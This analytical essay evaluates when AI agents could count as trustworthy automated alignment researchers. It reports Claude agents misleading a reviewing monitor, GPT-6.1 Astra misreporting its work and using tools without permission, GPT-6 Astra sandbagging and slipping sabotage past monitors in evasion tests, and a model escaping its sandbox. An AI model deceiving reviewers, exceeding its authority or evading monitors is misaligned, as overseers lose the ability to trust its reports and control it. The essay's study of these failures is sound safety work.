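Leike divided the tools for aligning an automated researcher into training methods and validation methods. Developers use training methods to make a model behave well and validation methods to check whether the training worked. One validation method is to look inside the network for evidence of a hidden plan. Developers don't select models for passing validation.

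A developer can lose this independence without meaning to. Suppose an unfaithful model has a 10% chance of passing a willingness test. If the developer adjusts the model after every failure and runs the test again, and the adjustments change nothing that matters, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

A developer who reports only the final pass makes a weak test look like strong evidence. The evaluator should therefore keep some scenarios out of development and ask the developer how many earlier versions failed.

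Refusals belong under coverage, because a person has to do the refused work and those hours count as human hours. Sabotage belongs under willingness. A model that exceeds its authority to finish a task also fails on willingness, because that condition requires it to do the assigned research within the limits it was given.

The definition needs a separate condition for honest reporting because a model can work hard for its user and still exaggerate the result. The experiment by Chen and colleagues included a good test, in which a monitor compared the short paper that each agent wrote in advance with the agent's code. The monitor rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. This catches false descriptions of the method, but someone still has to compare the agent's later claims about its results with the record.

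Each condition should be judged met, failed or not established. Experts may disagree so much, particularly about fuzzy work, that the test has no clear result. If "not failed" counted as "met", a system would pass every condition that nobody had tested.

### The 2026 Claude agents

The agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision ran on Opus 4.6, and those that worked on the ten alignment failures ran on Opus 4.8. Combining the evidence is generous to the agents because neither model has taken all the tests, but the verdict is still clear.

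| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task coverage | Failed | Humans chose the problems, the data and the measures of success |
| Skill on scored tasks | Not established, but close | The gains held up on unseen benchmarks, but no expert had the same time and feedback |
| Skill on fuzzy tasks | Not established | Neither experiment tested it |
| Willingness | Not established | Sabotage tests went fairly well, but there is no matched-task comparison |
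| Honest reporting | Failed | Some agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans |
| Assignment | Met within the experiments | Alignment was the agents' only work |

On coverage, the agents can work on more than one failure at a time. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on an open model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 on one with 72 billion, and these agents reduced all ten failures together. But humans had written the list of ten. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. They suggest training a forecaster to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, which would automate part of what humans did here. They also expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. An agent that learns from hundreds of half-hour training runs would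 then have far fewer results to learn from, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

The result on scored tasks comes close to passing, because the gains carried over to benchmarks the agents never saw. The comparison with human researchers is weaker evidence. People submitted ideas for seven failures, but for three of them no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had no usable human idea to beat.

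The clearest failure is in honest reporting. Chen and colleagues caught agents trying to mislead the reviewer in 8 of 1,601 cases. One agent that was copying the structure of a benchmark planned to describe its training data as "genuinely generic". The safeguards worked, but at a rate of 0.5%, a laboratory that ran 100,000 methods a year would have to catch about 500 attempts, plus any that the monitor didn't recognise.

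When a developer relies on automated research to decide whether its next model is safe, it seems reasonable to fail the agents for a rate of 0.5%. That means requiring that the system never knowingly deceive its reviewers in a test of this size, and accepting that the test can't rule out rarer deception. Human scientists also misreport their work and are still considered scientists, so an evaluator could instead set the limit at the rate found among human researchers, if anyone could measure it. But copies of one model can repeat the same deception in thousands of projects.

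AISI's sabotage tests are evidence of both models' willingness, but nobody has published a test that gives either model the same research task twice, once for an alignment purpose and once for a product purpose. Such a test would take few resources to run, and a poor result could change the verdict from "not established" to "failed".

### The later of two dates

Leike told Filan that the plan needed two parts, a system "smart enough to do it" and then the alignment to make it actually do it. He wasn't working on the first part, because many other people were and he was sure it would happen. That is the same-skills view in practice. It implies that the milestone falls at the later of two dates:

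date of the milestone = the later of (date of sufficient ability, date of sufficient trust)

If a company's model could do the research in March but the company had no good grounds to trust it until September, the milestone falls in September. During those six months, the company can bring the milestone closer by building better tests, finding out why the model misreports its results, and training it to stop, but not by making the model more capable.

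This also changes how people should forecast the milestone. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a company's AI will have the ability by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that people will have good grounds to trust it by then. The milestone requires both, so its chance is at most 50%, rather than the 80% that a forecast based only on capability would give. If the two are independent, the chance is 40%. It could be as low as 30% if trust mostly goes to models that are too weak for the work, which is plausible because weaker models are easier to check.

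The same model must have both the ability and the trust. A company might trust its 2026 model, which can't do the research, and own a 2027 model that can do the research but that it doesn't trust. It would then have no automated alignment researcher. Leike said that the two parts are "very intimately linked", and one link is that a more capable model needs new evidence of trustworthiness.

A benchmark of capabilities research can't show by itself that the milestone has been met. If alignment and capabilities research need the same skills, a high score is good evidence that a model can do alignment research, but no evidence that it can be trusted. Opus 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would probably get similar scores despite very different sabotage rates. If the fields need different skills, a high score isn't even good evidence of ability. The benchmark is more useful for showing that the milestone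 hasn't been met, because if the skills are the same, a model that can't do capabilities research can't do alignment research either.

The motivational reading can also go too far. If models find the fuzzy parts of research hard, they will be able to do scored capabilities research before they can do alignment research well enough, and a company could be waiting for both ability and trust. The conditions treat skill on scored tasks and skill on fuzzy tasks separately so that an evaluator can notice this.

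### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks from start to end without human help. But it was less honest with users than its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking for permission, and to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

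Under the six conditions, these are failures of honest reporting and of willingness. They don't show that the model had a hidden aim. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness", meaning that it gave up less easily. The improvement and the problems might have a common cause, since a model under stronger pressure to finish its tasks is more likely to ignore a limit or falsely claim success. A laboratory that used such a model for alignment research would sometimes receive reports of experiments that the model hadn't run.

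GPT-6.1 Astra is a case of ability without sufficient trust, but only for general work. The reports describe long tasks and writing, and don't cover whether the model could do alignment research at an expert's level. Someone who accepts the same-skills view will expect it to have that ability too. The decision was also about release to the public. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that the bar is extremely high when it ships them to users. An automated alignment researcher would work inside the company, where the bar for honest reporting should arguably be higher still, because its reports would help people decide whether later models are safe.

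GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra show how a company could lose the milestone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, reports that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within scope. If GPT-6 Astra had qualified as an automated alignment researcher, that status would not have carried over to GPT-6.1 Astra.

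Evidence of trustworthiness can also weaken while behaviour improves. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. In tests that pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the safeguards include a monitor that reads the chain of thought, so a verdict that relied on that monitor for the older model doesn't carry over to the newer one.

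A company can keep meeting the milestone when it trains a new model by leaving the alignment research to the old one until the new one passes, though its alignment team would then use a weaker tool than its capabilities team. OpenAI already has part of the procedure this would need, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before anyone uses it internally. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration for now.

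### Assigning the researchers

Unlike the first five conditions, which describe the AI, assignment depends on how its owner uses it. A company could have a model that meets all five and use it only to build stronger models.

Leike's argument that the smaller field gains more from automation depends on how the owner divides the AI workers. Take 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers again, this time with 10,000 AI workers to share between them, each as productive as one person. The result depends only on the ratios. If s is the share of the AI workers assigned to alignment, the two workforces grow by the factors

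alignment: 1 + 10,000s / 100 = 1 + 100s

capabilities: 1 + 10,000(1 − s) / 1,000 = 11 − 10s

| Share of AI workers on alignment | Alignment workforce grows | Capabilities workforce grows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal split) | 51 times | 6 times |
| 20% | 21 times | 9 times |
| 12% | 13 times | 9.8 times |
| 9.1% (in proportion to the humans) | 10.1 times | 10.1 times |
| 6% | 7 times | 10.4 times |

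Leike's argument works very well if automated researchers are split equally between alignment and capabilities, but a split proportional to the human workforce leaves the balance between the two fields unchanged. If alignment gets less than its share of the human workforce, automation makes the imbalance worse, so the assignment condition sets that share as the minimum.

These factors measure growth in the number of workers, and progress may not grow in proportion. A capabilities team can often use a model it doesn't trust, because a benchmark shows whether the new training method works. An alignment team may have to discard or redo work that it can't verify. If it can use only half of what its AI workers produce, a 12% share gives it the benefit of 600 workers instead of 1,200. Its effective workforce then grows by a factor of 7, which is less than the factor for capabilities. Capabilities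 research also improves the AI workers that both fields use, but this helps alignment only if the improved workers are still trustworthy.

Companies' commitments and disclosures mostly concern computing power, which is an imperfect guide to how many AI workers each field has. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% covered only the computing power it had secured by then, so if its total later grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total.

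*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, lists securing its research environments, expanding the monitoring of models' reasoning and advancing alignment research. An automated alignment researcher would do only the last of these. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If a company spends 20 units on monitoring for every 100 units of other work, monitoring makes up about 17% of the total. A company that reported this as alignment research would seem to be far above the 9.1% line even if it had done no alignment research.

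Anthropic has disclosed more. In its sample week, safety received 6% of its research computing power and 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. If Anthropic had one alignment researcher for every ten capabilities researchers, the first figure would be below the proportional share and the second above it. The second is closer to what the assignment condition measures, but both figures cover only one week and don't commit Anthropic to the same shares in the future.

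The verdict also depends on how Anthropic classed work that served both safety and capability. Suppose 6% of the total clearly served safety and another 8% served both. The safety share would be 6% under Anthropic's rule, which counts shared work as capability, 10% if the company split that work evenly, and 14% if it counted all of it as safety. Only the first is below 9.1%, so whether the company met the condition would depend on how it classed the shared work, which outsiders can't check from the percentage alone.
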